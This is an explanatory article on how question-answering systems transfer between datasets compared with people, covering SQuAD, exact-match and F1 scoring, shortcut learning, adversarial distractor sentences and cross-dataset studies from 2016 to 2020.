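# How well question-answering systems transfer to new question sets, compared with people

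## Question-answering datasets and what transfer between them means

Question answering is the branch of natural language processing that builds systems to answer questions asked in ordinary language. Since 2016, much of its research has relied on datasets, large collections of questions with known answers, which researchers use both to train systems and to score them. *QA Dataset Explosion* (Rogers, Gardner and Augenstein, 2021) counted more than 80 new datasets within two years. A system that scores well on one dataset often scores much worse on another.

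In *How Can We Accelerate Progress Towards Human-like Linguistic Generalization?*, Linzen (2020) defended a version of the claim that a trained system needs retraining for each new set of questions and a person does not. He wrote that people quickly learn to do new things with language, while the deep learning systems of the time "require extensive instruction on each new task". Taken literally, the claim describes older systems, because the large language models in use in 2026 answer most kinds of question straight from a prompt. The remaining task is to measure how much of a system's or a person's score on one set of questions carries over to another.

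Linzen also cautioned that such comparisons are arguably unfair to the humans. The system has already trained on hundreds of thousands of examples in the dataset's style, while the humans have only their general command of the language.

### What a dataset contains

An entry in a typical reading-comprehension dataset has a passage, a question about it, and one or more reference answers, which the dataset's makers accept as correct. In an example from *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016), which introduced the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, the passage says that precipitation "falls under gravity", the question is "What causes precipitation to fall?", and the reference answer is "gravity". In this format, called extractive question answering, the system answers by marking a stretch of words in the passage. This makes scoring easy but excludes most questions about what a text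 implies without stating. Other datasets use multiple-choice, yes-or-no, or free-text answers.

Datasets differ most in where their questions come from. For SQuAD, Rajpurkar and colleagues hired crowd workers, people who do small paid tasks online. Each worker saw a Wikipedia paragraph and had four minutes to write up to five questions and highlight the answers. The interface blocked copying and pasting and reminded workers to use their own words. Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues later pointed out in *Natural Questions* (2019) that workers who write questions with the answer in view still tend to echo the paragraph.

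Joshi, Choi and colleagues (2017) built *TriviaQA* in the opposite order, taking questions from 14 trivia and quiz websites and then searching Bing and Wikipedia for documents that might answer them. One question asks which acclaimed 1961 commando film took its inspiration from the Dodecanese Campaign of the Second World War (*The Guns of Navarone*). The quiz writer had never seen the document that the dataset pairs with the question. Joshi and colleagues kept a document if the answer's words appeared anywhere in it, which does not guarantee that it supports the answer. When a person checked a sample for them, the evidence was sufficient for 79.7% of the questions with Wikipedia documents and 75.4% of those with web documents. The documents are also long, averaging 2,895 words.

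Questions can also come from search logs. Kwiatkowski and colleagues took queries of eight words or more that several people had typed into Google, such as "who owned most of the railroads in the 1800s", and kept those for which a Wikipedia page appeared among the top five results. About 50 annotators then looked for an answer on that page. They found a passage that answered the question in 49% of cases, and a short answer or a yes-or-no answer in 36%. The unanswered questions stayed in the dataset, so a system also has to decide whether to answer.

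Rogers and colleagues distinguish questions from people who want to know something from questions by people who already know the answer and want to test a reader. They acknowledge that the distinction is not always clear. "Which program at Notre Dame offers a Master of Education degree?" is in SQuAD, a dataset of the second kind, but an applicant could ask it too. The two kinds still differ. Questions from real searches are often ambiguous or rest on a false assumption, and they seldom need complicated reasoning, because people do not expect a search engine to handle it.

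The makers of a question-answering dataset divide it into three parts. A system learns from the training set. Researchers use the development set to compare versions of the system and choose settings. They use the test set, whose answers the makers often keep private, to get the final score. Rajpurkar and colleagues split SQuAD's 536 articles at random, with 80% for training and 10% for each of the other parts. Because they split by article, every test question is about an article that is not in the training set.

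### Exact match and F1

Two scores recur throughout this literature. Both compare the system's answer with the reference after removing punctuation, differences of case, and the articles "a", "an" and "the". Exact match (EM) is the percentage of answers that are then identical to a reference answer. F1 gives partial credit for shared words. It combines precision, the share of the system's words that are in the reference, with recall, the share of the reference's words that are in the system's answer:

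$$P = \frac{\text{shared words}}{\text{words in the system's answer}}, \qquad R = \frac{\text{shared words}}{\text{words in the reference}}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The last expression is the harmonic mean, which stays low if either quantity is low.

Suppose the reference is "Charles III" and the system answers "King Charles III". Two of the answer's three words are in the reference, so precision is 2/3. Both reference words are in the answer, so recall is 1. F1 is then (2 × 2/3 × 1) / (2/3 + 1) = 0.8, and exact match is 0. Sen and Saffari (2020) used this pair in *What do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets?* to explain why they preferred F1. They used the longer form as the reference, which swaps precision and recall but leaves F1 at 0.8.

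With several reference answers, the evaluation script takes the best match. Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, set out the rule formally. For each question, compute F1 against every reference answer and keep the highest value; the system's score is the average of these values over the *N* questions in the test set:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{j=1}^{N} \max_{k} F_1(s_j, r_{jk})$$

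Here *s* with index *j* is the system's answer to question *j*, and *r* with indices *j* and *k* is the *k*-th reference answer to that question. Papers usually multiply the result by 100, so "a drop of ten points" refers to that scale.

F1 measures agreement in wording, which affects measurements of transfer. The answer "Charles II" scores 0.5 against "Charles III", although it names the wrong king. A correct answer can also score badly because it is much shorter or longer than the reference answer. Sen and Saffari found that reference answers average three words in SQuAD and 14 in QuAC, a dataset of conversations in which one person asks about a Wikipedia article and another replies with an excerpt. A system trained to give SQuAD-length answers, or a person who answers briefly, might return only the three most important words of a 14-word reference. Either would have perfect precision,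 a recall of 3/14, and an F1 of about 0.35.

### How a system comes to answer questions

The systems are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Pretraining first sets these parameters by training the network on large amounts of ordinary text, usually to predict missing or following words. Linzen estimated that BERT, a 2018 Google model that most of the early transfer studies used, was pretrained on about 3.3 billion words, and the T5 model a year later on about 130 billion. He estimated that a person encounters fewer than 100 million words before adulthood.

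Fine-tuning then trains the pretrained model further on examples of one task or dataset. In *Learning and Evaluating General Linguistic Intelligence* (Yogatama, de Masson d'Autume and colleagues, 2019), BERT fine-tuned on SQuAD reached an F1 of 86.5, while a network of similar design given the same SQuAD training without pretraining reached 14.9. Even with pretraining, BERT needed around 40,000 SQuAD examples before its score came close to levelling off.

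A zero-shot test gives the model no training examples from the target dataset. The term covers both a model fine-tuned on SQuAD and then tested on TriviaQA, and a pretrained model given only a written question or instruction. These situations are quite different, so a zero-shot score means little unless the reader knows what the model was trained on.

In-context learning puts a few worked examples into the prompt, ahead of the question. The model's parameters do not change, so the effect lasts only while the examples remain in the prompt. A few examples can show a model how long an answer should be, which is roughly what a person learns from a sample exam question. In *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, a review of more than 400 papers, Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022) warn that few studies using prompted tests examine how the test questions relate to the pretraining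 text, and that often nobody outside the developer can. The questions may therefore be less new to the model than they look.

### Why a held-out test set covers only its own source

A dataset's makers follow some process that produces inputs *x* (a passage with a question) and reference answers *y*, with probability *p(x, y)* for each pair. The average score on a random test set estimates a system's expected score under *p*. This estimate can be precise, and Miller and colleagues had a typical margin of error of 0.6 F1 points on a new set of 7,938 questions. But it guarantees nothing about the system's score on another source, which has its own process *q(x, y)*. Two systems could tie on the test set because they give the same answers to every input that *p* produces, yet one of them could fail on every input that only *q* produces. Researchers have to test systems on both sources to find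 out whether the scores correlate in practice.

Real datasets contain patterns that a system can exploit. Linzen gives an example from natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. Crowd workers who had to write a contradicting sentence often just inserted "not". A system can therefore score well by answering "contradiction" whenever it finds a negation, and this works on the test set too because the random split gives it the same pattern. The rule fails on a pair such as "the man is awake" and "the man is not sleeping", where the second sentence follows from the first. A shortcut is a rule of this kind, which gives right answers on one dataset without the ability the dataset's makers meant to test.

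Distribution shift is the general name for a difference between the data a system learned from and the data that researchers test it on. Hupkes and colleagues sort shifts by factoring the distribution:

$$p(x, y) = p(x)\,p(y \mid x)$$

If only *p(x)* changes, the inputs differ but the right answer to any given input stays the same. This is covariate shift. If *p(y | x)* changes, the same input has a different right answer, which they call label shift. Their example is "it doesn't run", which is criticism when said of software but praise when said of mascara. Both factors can change together.

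In question answering, moving from encyclopedia articles to product reviews mainly changes *p(x)*. A new rule about how much of a sentence to mark as the answer changes *p(y | x)*. Neither a system nor a person can work out an unseen rule of this kind through reading skill alone, but an instruction in the prompt can supply it. Hupkes and colleagues make this point formally, noting that a label shift becomes a covariate shift once the input specifies the task or domain.

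### Four things that go by the name of transfer

In much of machine learning, "transfer" means that training on one dataset makes it easier to learn another. *MultiQA* (Talmor and Berant, 2019) describes earlier work in which researchers trained on a large dataset and then moved to a smaller one. Such experiments allow further training on the target dataset. Comparisons between people and machines mostly concern performance without that further training, where "transfer" can mean at least four different tests.

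The mildest test of transfer uses new questions from the same source. Miller and colleagues drew 48 more articles from the list of 10,000 used for SQuAD, then had crowd workers write questions about them under nearly the same instructions. A large drop in scores on the new questions would suggest that years of competition had fitted systems to SQuAD's particular test questions.

Researchers can also change only the source text. The same team ran their procedure on *New York Times* articles, Reddit posts and Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products, with passages of matching length. After allowing for over-tuning to the old test set and for chance in drawing the new one, a drop in score suggests that the change of text is responsible. It is harder to establish which feature of the text causes the drop. Differences in answer type, sentence structure and the reasoning required explained little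 of the drops they found.

Moving to a different dataset usually changes many things at once. Fisch, Talmor and colleagues converted 18 datasets to a single extractive format for a competition, described in *MRQA 2019 Shared Task* (2019), but large differences remained. Average passage length ranged from 25 to 792 tokens (words or punctuation marks). They classified nine of the datasets as having questions written independently of the passage. That classification is debatable, because they include NewsQA, whose question writers saw a news story's headline and summary but not the story, and Joshi and colleagues do not count it as independent.

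Researchers disagree about what a drop in score from one dataset to another means. Yogatama and colleagues treat it as a sign that a system has solved a dataset but not the task, and Sen and Saffari argue that a good reader should cope with any differences between datasets. Miller and colleagues are warier of such comparisons because human scores also vary between datasets, with a gap of ten F1 points between SQuAD and NewsQA, so some of the drop comes from the datasets themselves. Their human answerers, who were the paper's authors, each did 500 practice questions and compared their answers with the reference answers, partly because newcomers do not know how much detail a SQuAD answer should include. Since people also have to learn a dataset's conventions, a fair comparison should consider how much practice people and systems each need.

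The largest change is to a new kind of task, for instance from marking answers in a passage to judging whether one sentence contradicts another. A fine-tuned model of BERT's generation could not attempt this without a new output layer and training for it. The line between question answering and other tasks has since become harder to draw, because almost any task can take the form of a question ("What is the sentiment of this review?"). Rogers and colleagues suggest checking how easily one could replace a dataset's questions with bare code numbers. If this would lose nothing, as with sentiment, the dataset uses question answering only as a format.

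The later results differ in which of these four tests they concern. The cross-dataset experiments of 2019 and 2020 change the text, questions and conventions together, while the closest comparison of people and models changes only the text. Work on written instructions and the 2026 tests on tasks designed to be new mostly concern new kinds of task. A system's performance can fall sharply under one of these changes and hardly at all under another.

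## 2016–2018: Human-level scores on one dataset and the first failures

Rajpurkar and colleagues released SQuAD in June 2016 with 107,785 questions on 23,215 Wikipedia paragraphs. Earlier reading datasets with hand-written questions were about a hundredth of that size, too small to train a neural network well. Larger datasets had automatically generated questions, made for instance by blanking out a name in the summary of a news story. In *A Thorough Examination of the CNN/Daily Mail Reading Comprehension Task*, Chen, Bolton and Manning (2016) found that simple systems already answered 73.6% and 76.6% of the questions in two such datasets correctly, which they believed was close to the highest possible score.

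Systems took longer to reach human-level scores on SQuAD. In January 2018, 19 months after its release, two companies announced systems that had matched or beaten the human score. The significance of that result depends on where the human score came from.

### The first human baseline

Rajpurkar and colleagues collected at least two answers from other crowd workers to each question in the development and test sets, besides the question writer's own. They asked these workers for the shortest stretch of text that answered the question. The pay was $9 an hour and the recommended pace was five questions in two minutes, or 24 seconds and six cents per answer.

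To get a human score, they treated the second answer to each question as a system's prediction and scored it against the other answers. On the test set, this gave an exact match of 77.0 and an F1 of 86.8. Most mismatches were over where a phrase begins or ends, so one worker might mark "monsoon trough" where another marked "movement of the monsoon trough". On the development set, people reached an F1 of 93.9 when the answer was a date, which has obvious boundaries, and 82.4 when it was a verb phrase.

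The baseline therefore measures how well one hurried crowd worker agrees with a couple of others, which understates what a careful reader can do. As Miller and colleagues point out, the workers got no feedback that could have taught them SQuAD's conventions. The scoring also slightly favoured systems, which could match any of the reference answers. The human answer was taken from that same set, so it had one fewer to match.

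Vague questions also lowered the human score. Full Fact's *Are computers getting better than humans at reading?* (2018) describes a question about the home of the Scottish Parliament. One worker answered "Edinburgh" and two answered "Scottish Parliament building". "Edinburgh" is a reasonable answer, but it scores zero against the other two because it shares no words with them.

Other measurements of human performance on SQuAD gave quite different results. *NewsQA* (2016), which introduced the dataset of that name, used a different method and reports a human F1 of only 80.7 on SQuAD. The usual human figures for SQuAD 1.1 are an exact match of 82.304 and an F1 of 91.221, as in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020). In Jia and Liang (2017), *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, a majority vote among three crowd workers reached an F1 of 92.6 on a sample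 of 1,000 development questions. The samples and versions differ somewhat, but much of the spread of nearly 12 F1 points probably comes from the method. In 2020, Miller and colleagues got an even stronger human baseline from people who had practised.

### The announcements of January 2018

Rajpurkar and colleagues' own system used logistic regression, a simple statistical method, on features such as the number of rare words shared by the question and the sentence containing a candidate answer. It reached an F1 of 51.0 on the test set, compared with about 20 for a baseline that only counted overlapping words. It picked the right sentence 79.3% of the time, so its main difficulty was selecting the right words within that sentence.

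They also noticed that the system's score fell as the question's grammar diverged from that of the sentence containing the answer, while people's scores stayed level. They suggested that the size of such a fall could help show whether a model was generalising in the right way. However, the leaderboard ranked systems by their overall score, which rose fast. Neural networks reached an F1 of 70.3 within about four months, 77.8 by November 2016 and 84.7 by mid-2017.

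In January 2018 Alibaba reported a score of 82.44 and Microsoft 82.650, while people scored 82.304. *Computer AI Can Now Read Better Than You Do* (2018), a Bloomberg story in Fortune, reported Alibaba's claim that a machine had outdone people in such a contest for the first time. It also described the test as having more than 100,000 questions, but that is the size of the whole dataset. The test set has 9,533 questions, so Alibaba's lead over people was about 13 questions and Microsoft's was about 33.

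All three figures are exact-match scores, the stricter of SQuAD's two measures. People scored nearly nine points lower on exact match than on F1, which suggests that many of their answers counted as wrong overlapped with a reference answer. A system could gain a lot on exact match by learning from the more than 87,000 training questions where SQuAD's workers usually started and ended an answer.

Several researchers objected to the comparison at the time. Yoav Goldberg, a computer scientist at Bar-Ilan University, told Full Fact that the human evaluation had checked the quality of the dataset, not people's abilities. In an Associated Press report, *AI can read! Tech firms race to smarten up thinking machines* (2018), Michael Littman of Brown University argued that nobody can do better than people on a test where people define the right answers. This is true of people collectively, but a system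 can still agree with the crowd more often than one unpractised person does, which is roughly what the two companies had shown.

Microsoft claimed only that its system answered questions "as well as a human", and its chief technology officer wrote that computers were still a long way from reading general text as people do. According to the same Associated Press report, Microsoft's system was asked which Carolina Panthers player had the most interceptions in the 2015 season and chose a player with four over one with seven. The passage contained the right answer, but finding it required comparing two numbers.

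### How a shortcut passes the test

By then researchers had been collecting evidence for almost a year that SQuAD systems relied on shortcuts. In the constructed example below, one rule is to read the passage and work out when the event happened, and the other is to find the words the passage shares with the question and pick the nearest date.

| Passage | Question | Answer from reading | Nearest date |
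|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge opened in 1931, and the city widened it in 1958. | When did the bridge open? | 1931 | 1931 |
| Fire destroyed the mill in 1874, and its owner rebuilt it in 1880. | When did fire destroy the mill? | 1874 | 1874 |
| The new station, planned since 1936, opened after long delays in 1951. | When did the new station open? | 1951 | 1936 |

If every training question is like the first two rows, both rules give the right answer every time, so neither training nor a random test set can distinguish them. They give different answers only on the third row, where another date comes between the station and its opening date. This problem is now commonly called "shortcut learning", as in the title of *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020).

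A SQuAD system was given a passage that lists July 8, 1905 as the date of Fresno's record high temperature and January 6, 1913 as the date of its record low. Asked for the date of the record low, it answered with the 1905 date. Weissenborn, Wiese and Seiffe (2017) give this example in *Making Neural QA as Simple as Possible but not Simpler*, where they tested how well a simple rule works on SQuAD. The rule chooses a stretch of text that fits the type of answer the question asks for (a time for "when", a person for "who") and has many of the question's words nearby.

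They first built a small network around this rule. It scored each candidate by its type and by how many question words appeared within 5, 10 and 20 words on either side, with little regard for word order. Its F1 on the development set was 56.2, above that of Rajpurkar and colleagues' logistic regression. They then built FastQA, which processes the passage in order, with a marker on each word that also occurs in the question. Adding a yes-or-no version of this marker to a basic version of the network raised F1 from 58.2 to 71.8. The finished FastQA scored 77.1 on the test set, compared with 77.9 for the best earlier single system.

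Despite its simple design, FastQA could in principle learn more than the rule, so its high scores do not prove that it follows the rule. Weissenborn and colleagues therefore inspected its answers by hand. The rule accounted for 44 of 50 correct answers and 35 of 55 errors. The errors are better evidence, because a careful reader would also have given the 44 correct answers but would not have made mistakes that come from applying the rule where it fails. Weissenborn and colleagues concluded that FastQA, and probably its more complicated rivals, had mostly learned the rule.

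### How much of SQuAD is easy

Sugawara, Inui and colleagues (2018), in *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Easier?*, tested how many questions in 12 datasets a system could answer from partial information. On SQuAD they used BiDAF, a widely used neural network that had once led the leaderboard. Their version scored an F1 of 77.2 with the full questions, 44.6 with only the first four words of each question, and 25.0 with only the first two. Two words such as "when did" are often enough to find the answer if the passage contains a single date.

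They also identified the sentence in each passage that shared the most words with the question. In SQuAD, that sentence contained the answer 76.3% of the time. BiDAF scored 80.6 on the questions where it did and 66.4 on the rest.

Sugawara and colleagues then separated out the hard questions, which were those BiDAF scored zero on when given only their first two words and whose answer was outside the sentence most similar to the question. These made up 15.7% of SQuAD, and BiDAF's F1 on them was 45.2. The lower score is partly a result of the selection method, since BiDAF's own failures on the shortened questions helped to determine which ones counted as hard. Ambiguity was also more common among the hard questions. In samples of 30, the researchers judged 13.3% of the hard questions ambiguous, against 3.3% of the easy ones. But the hard questions did seem to require more of a reader. Among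 the valid questions in the samples, matching words was enough for 59.1% of the easy ones and 21.7% of the hard ones, while background knowledge was needed for 22.7% of the easy ones and 47.8% of the hard ones.

A third study, *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, shows the limits of the shortcut explanation. Kaushik and Lipton (2018) removed either the question or the passage. To remove the question, they assigned questions to passages at random, so that the question carried no information about the answer. To remove the passage, they kept the candidate answers but surrounded them with random words.

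On some datasets, systems often answered correctly without a useful question or without the passage. On bAbI, a set of 20 artificial tasks that a program generates from templates, a system with no useful question was right more than half the time on 14 tasks. On the Children's Book Test, where systems fill in a word missing from a story, one system found missing verbs slightly more often without the story (55.7%) than with it (52.5%). On SQuAD, by contrast, a strong system's F1 fell from 79.1 to 14.8 with only the passage and to 4.0 with only the question. Kaushik and Lipton called SQuAD "unusually carefully-designed".

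This is compatible with the other two studies. The rule that Weissenborn and colleagues described needs both the question and the passage, because it matches one to the other. Sugawara and colleagues' two-word questions also left the passage intact. Kaushik and Lipton's test rules out the cruder shortcut of ignoring the question or the passage, but a system could pass it by matching words without understanding either text. Sen and Saffari later ran similar probes on BERT.

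### Adding a distracting sentence

If a system depends on matching words, it should fail when a passage contains a second sentence that matches the question but does not answer it. Jia and Liang tested this in July 2017, half a year before the announcements, by adding one sentence to the end of a SQuAD passage and leaving the question and the right answer unchanged.

One of their passages is about the quarterback Peyton Manning. It mentions that John Elway held an earlier age record, having led the Broncos to victory in Super Bowl XXXIII at 38. The question asks for the name of the quarterback who was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII. Their main procedure, AddSent, makes the distracting sentence in four steps:

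1. A program changes key words in the question so that it asks about something else. Nouns and adjectives become their opposites, and names and numbers become similar ones. Here "38" becomes "37" and "Super Bowl XXXIII" becomes "Champ Bowl XXXIV".
2. It picks a fake answer of the same type as the real one from a fixed list. For a person, this is "Jeff Dean".
3. About 50 hand-written rules turn the altered question and the fake answer into a statement.
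4. Five crowd workers each correct the statement's grammar, and three others reject any version that is ungrammatical or conflicts with the right answer.

When the sentence "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV" was added to the passage, one system changed its answer from "John Elway" to "Jeff Dean".

The crowd workers' corrections give up to five versions of each sentence, and AddSent keeps whichever one lowers the system's score most. Jia and Liang tested 16 published systems this way on 1,000 questions from the development set. The average F1 fell from 75.4 to 36.4, and every system had a large drop. In a check of four systems, 96.6% of the new errors were answers taken from the added sentence. Jia and Liang examined 100 failures by hand and found only one where the added sentence could count as an answer to the question.

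People did much better, but their score also fell, from 92.6 to 79.5. Most of that drop comes from scoring each question by the worst of several attempts. People occasionally slip on any passage, so the more versions of a question they answer, the more likely they are to get at least one wrong. If readers slipped at random on 4% of questions, they would get at least one of five versions wrong about 18% of the time. Only 27.3% of people's new errors came from the added sentence.

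The AddOneSent variant gives a fairer comparison because it adds one approved sentence at random, without checking its effect. On it, people scored 89.2, a drop of 3.4 points, while the 16 systems averaged 46.6, a drop of nearly 29. The systems date from 2016 and 2017, before BERT, so these scores do not describe current models.

The same explanation fits the systems' successes, since they tended to answer correctly despite the added sentence when the question repeated a phrase from the original passage word for word. For one version of BiDAF, 41.5% of the questions it still got right shared four consecutive words with the passage, compared with 21.0% of those it now got wrong. Jia and Liang called the weakness "overstability", meaning that the systems treated two sentences as equivalent even when a changed name or number gave them different meanings.

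Training on altered passages helped much less when the test passages were altered in a different way. A version of BiDAF retrained with distracting sentences scored 70.4 on AddSent, up from 34.8. When Jia and Liang moved the distracting sentence to the start of the passage and used different fake answers, the retrained system scored 39.2. It had apparently learned another shortcut, which was to ignore the last sentence and reject names used as fake answers in training, such as Jeff Dean.

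One objection to these results is that the altered passages are artificial. Wikipedia's editors do not end a paragraph about Peyton Manning with a sentence about a Champ Bowl, or choose the sentence that would most confuse a particular program. Miller and colleagues describe the remaining hope that systems that fail on such passages might still cope with a natural change, such as a move from Wikipedia to newspaper articles.

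The reply has some merit. Jia and Liang showed that the systems could not reliably tell a sentence that answers a question from one that merely resembles it. They did not show how often this would lead to wrong answers in ordinary text. Passages like the one about Fresno do contain misleading sentences that nobody planted, but an F1 of 36.4 on altered passages does not measure how common such sentences are. Testing more alterations would not have settled this either, since retraining could fix a system's errors on one kind of alteration but barely reduce its errors on the next. Researchers needed passages and questions that people had written for ordinary reasons, from sources the systems had not been trained on.

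## 2019–2020: Models tested on datasets they were not trained on

By 2019, researchers could test models on one another's datasets, whose questions had not been designed to fool a particular system. A model fine-tuned on SQuAD could be run on TriviaQA or QuAC without further training, because all three accept a span of the passage as the answer. Four studies in 2019 and 2020 ran this kind of test on a range of datasets. Scores nearly always fell, but the size of the drop depends on the comparison, and part of it has little to do with reading comprehension.

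### One model on five datasets

Yogatama and colleagues tested their best SQuAD model, a version of BERT with 110 million parameters, on four other sets of questions. Besides TriviaQA and QuAC, they used QA-SRL, which has questions about the roles of people and things in a single sentence, and QA-ZRE, which has questions made from templates such as "Where was x educated?". They left out all unanswerable questions.

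They also trained a copy of BERT on all five datasets and two natural language inference datasets, drawing each batch from one randomly chosen dataset. Its F1 scores indicate how well a model of this size can do when its training data includes examples from the dataset it is tested on.

| Tested on | Trained on SQuAD only | Trained on all the datasets |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 86.5 | 85.4 |
| QA-SRL | 77.5 | 85.0 |
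| QuAC | 56.2 | 60.0 |
| QA-ZRE | 55.3 | 88.2 |
| TriviaQA | 35.6 | 72.5 |

A fair measure of transfer compares a model's score on a new dataset with that of a model trained on that dataset, rather than with its own score on the dataset it was trained on. The SQuAD model scored 30 points lower on QuAC than on SQuAD, but the model trained on QuAC did less than four points better, so most of the drop reflects how hard QuAC was for this kind of model. The SQuAD model transferred much worse to TriviaQA, where it scored 37 points below what the same network could achieve with suitable training.

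Yogatama and colleagues distinguish solving a dataset from solving a task. A model solves a dataset by scoring well on new questions from the same source, but to solve the task it would have to learn something general enough to work on other datasets that test the same ability. They concluded that their models had overfitted to the quirks of SQuAD. The overfitting seems to be partial, since the SQuAD model in the table kept most of its ability on QA-SRL and lost about half of it on TriviaQA.

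Training on the datasets one after another did not solve the problem. Further training the SQuAD model on TriviaQA alone quickly lowered its SQuAD score, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. No learning rate (how much each batch changes the parameters) in the wide range tested gave good TriviaQA results without this loss. The same thing happened with natural language inference, even though that task had its own output layer, so the training must have altered the layers that the tasks share. Mixing the datasets at random avoided the forgetting and lowered the SQuAD score by only about one point, but it requires having every dataset at the start or retraining on all of them whenever a new one arrives.

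### Measuring how quickly a model learns

A model's final score doesn't show how many examples it needed. A model that reaches 90% accuracy after a hundred examples and then stops improving ends with a lower score than one that needs a million examples to reach 90% and levels off at 92%. Yogatama and colleagues argued that the first model is the better learner, and proposed a measure called online codelength that takes into account how quickly a model learns.

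They explain it with two people. Alice has a list of questions with their answers, and Bob has only the questions. Alice wants to send Bob the answers in as few bits as possible. They agree beforehand on a network, its starting parameters and a training procedure. Alice sends the first answer without any help from the network, and both of them train their copies on it. The copies stay identical, so she can use the network's predictions to shorten her next message. An answer to which the network gives probability *p* costs −log₂ *p* bits, which is 1 bit for a probability of 1/2 and 10 bits for a probability of 1/1,024. The total for *N* examples is

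$$\text{codelength} = \log_2 K + \sum_{i=2}^{N} \log_2 \frac{1}{p_i}$$

Here *K* is the number of possible answers, so the first term is the length of the code needed to send the first answer without the network's help. *pᵢ* is the probability that the network gives to the right answer to question *i* after training on all the earlier examples. A network that learns from few examples soon gives the right answers high probability, so its total is small. Retraining after every example would take too much computation, so the researchers divided SQuAD's training set into blocks of 10,000 and retrained after each block.

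BERT had a codelength of 102.4 kilobits on SQuAD. Training it first on TriviaQA, QuAC and several other tasks reduced the codelength to 31.7 kilobits but raised the final F1 only from 86.5 to 87.1. With this extra training, BERT had an F1 of 62.9 before it saw any SQuAD examples. The other datasets therefore taught it much of what SQuAD requires, although 24 points of F1 still depended on SQuAD's own examples.

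The saving in bits overstates how much better the model had learned to read. Plain BERT starts with an untrained output layer, so Alice has to send the first 10,000 answers using as many bits as blind guessing would require. Yogatama and colleagues name this as a major reason for the difference. They compare the extra training to learning what a question-answering task is, which a person can learn from a sentence of instructions.

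### Equal training sets and ten datasets

Yogatama and colleagues had tested transfer from one source dataset. Talmor and Berant, in *MultiQA*, trained separate models on five large datasets, using TriviaQA in two versions with different documents. They took 75,000 examples from each so that no source had a size advantage. They tested the models on ten datasets and compared each result with that of a model trained on that dataset.

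Some of the exact-match scores for BERT appear below. SearchQA has questions from the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Its passages, like those in this version of TriviaQA, are snippets of web pages from Google. CQ has real search queries, also with web snippets. WikiHop requires combining facts from several Wikipedia paragraphs.

| Trained on | SQuAD | NewsQA | SearchQA | WikiHop | CQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
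| SQuAD | – | 31.8 | 8.4 | 4.6 | 23.6 |
| NewsQA | 60.4 | – | 10.1 | 7.1 | 24.1 |
| SearchQA | 23.3 | 12.7 | – | 12.4 | 30.3 |
| TriviaQA | 36.3 | 18.8 | 39.2 | 6.3 | 35.4 |
| The target itself | 78.0 | 46.0 | 52.2 | 52.9 | 30.8 |

For each target dataset, Talmor and Berant compared the model trained on it with the best model trained on another dataset. The model from the other dataset scored 31.5% lower on average. This is a relative loss, so a fall from 78.0 to 60.4 on SQuAD counts as 23%. The loss varied widely between datasets. It was only 12% from SearchQA to TriviaQA, which both pair trivia questions with web snippets, but 76% for the best source on WikiHop. The average uses the best source for each target, and a model from another source can lose more, as the SQuAD model did when it lost 84% on SearchQA.

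CQ is the exception, since the model trained on TriviaQA scored 35.4 on it without any CQ examples, while the model trained on CQ scored 30.8. CQ has only about 1,300 training examples, and 75,000 similar examples from TriviaQA were evidently more useful. A model trained on the target dataset is therefore a good baseline for measuring transfer only if that dataset has enough examples to learn from.

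Talmor and Berant attribute the losses to differences between datasets in the language of the documents, the language of the questions, and the kind of reasoning or linguistic skill tested. Losses grew as more of these differed.

The evidence is best for the effect of changing the documents, because TriviaQA's questions come with several sets of them. A model trained with Wikipedia pages scored 48.4 when tested with Google snippets, compared with 60.7 for a model trained with the snippets. A model trained with the snippets scored 43.3 when tested with Wikipedia pages, compared with 50.1 for a model trained with the pages. The questions came from the same collection in each case, so the change of documents accounts for the relative losses of 20% and 14%.

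The way questions are written may affect transfer, as with HotpotQA and WikiHop. Both datasets require combining facts from different Wikipedia paragraphs, yet a model trained on HotpotQA scored only 10.2 on WikiHop. HotpotQA's questions are ordinary English sentences, while a WikiHop question is just the name of a thing and a relation, taken from a database. After further training on at most 15,000 WikiHop examples, models first trained on other datasets scored around 50.

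DROP illustrates the third cause. Like SQuAD, it has questions that crowd workers wrote about Wikipedia paragraphs, but many of them involve quantities. A model trained on SQuAD scored 5.5 on DROP. A model trained on DROP itself scored only 17.9, partly because these models could only select text from the passage, and most of DROP's answers do not appear there. These last two comparisons are weaker than the one with TriviaQA's documents because the datasets in each pair also differ in other ways.

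Broader training improved zero-shot scores somewhat. BERT's scores were on average 21.2% higher than those of DocQA, a network without BERT's pretraining. The gain was larger on Wikipedia and news than on web snippets, and BERT's pretraining text included Wikipedia. Talmor and Berant also trained models on a mix of examples from all five large datasets. Increasing the mix from 37,000 to 375,000 examples raised zero-shot scores on the five small datasets by 26% on average, mostly because the score on DROP rose from 6.3 to 11.3. Scores on the other four rose by 8% to 17%.

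A larger BERT trained on the 375,000 examples also did better on the SQuAD passages to which Jia and Liang had added distracting sentences in 2017. It scored an F1 of 73.1, compared with 66.3 for the same network trained only on SQuAD. The 16 systems in the original test had averaged 36.4.

### A competition with twelve held-out datasets

Later in 2019, Fisch and colleagues ran a competition based on the same idea. They gave ten teams the same six training datasets (SQuAD, NewsQA, TriviaQA, SearchQA, HotpotQA and Natural Questions) and barred them from training on any other question-answering data. They ranked the systems by average F1 on twelve other datasets. The teams received some development questions from six of these but did not know what the other six were. The passages included biomedical abstracts, film plots, school textbooks, children's stories and lecture transcripts.

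| System | Six training datasets | Twelve held-out datasets |
|---|---|---|
| D-Net (Baidu) | 84.1 | 72.5 |
| Delphi (Apple) | 82.3 | 70.8 |
| Organisers' larger BERT | 76.3 | 61.8 |
| Organisers' smaller BERT | 74.7 | 58.5 |

The better systems had smaller gaps between the two columns. D-Net's gap was 11.6 points, and the smaller BERT's was 16.2. The gaps don't measure transfer loss alone, because the columns cover different datasets and some are harder than others. D-Net scored 89.0 on questions made from templates about single facts, but 53.5 on RACE, which comes from English exams for Chinese high-school students.

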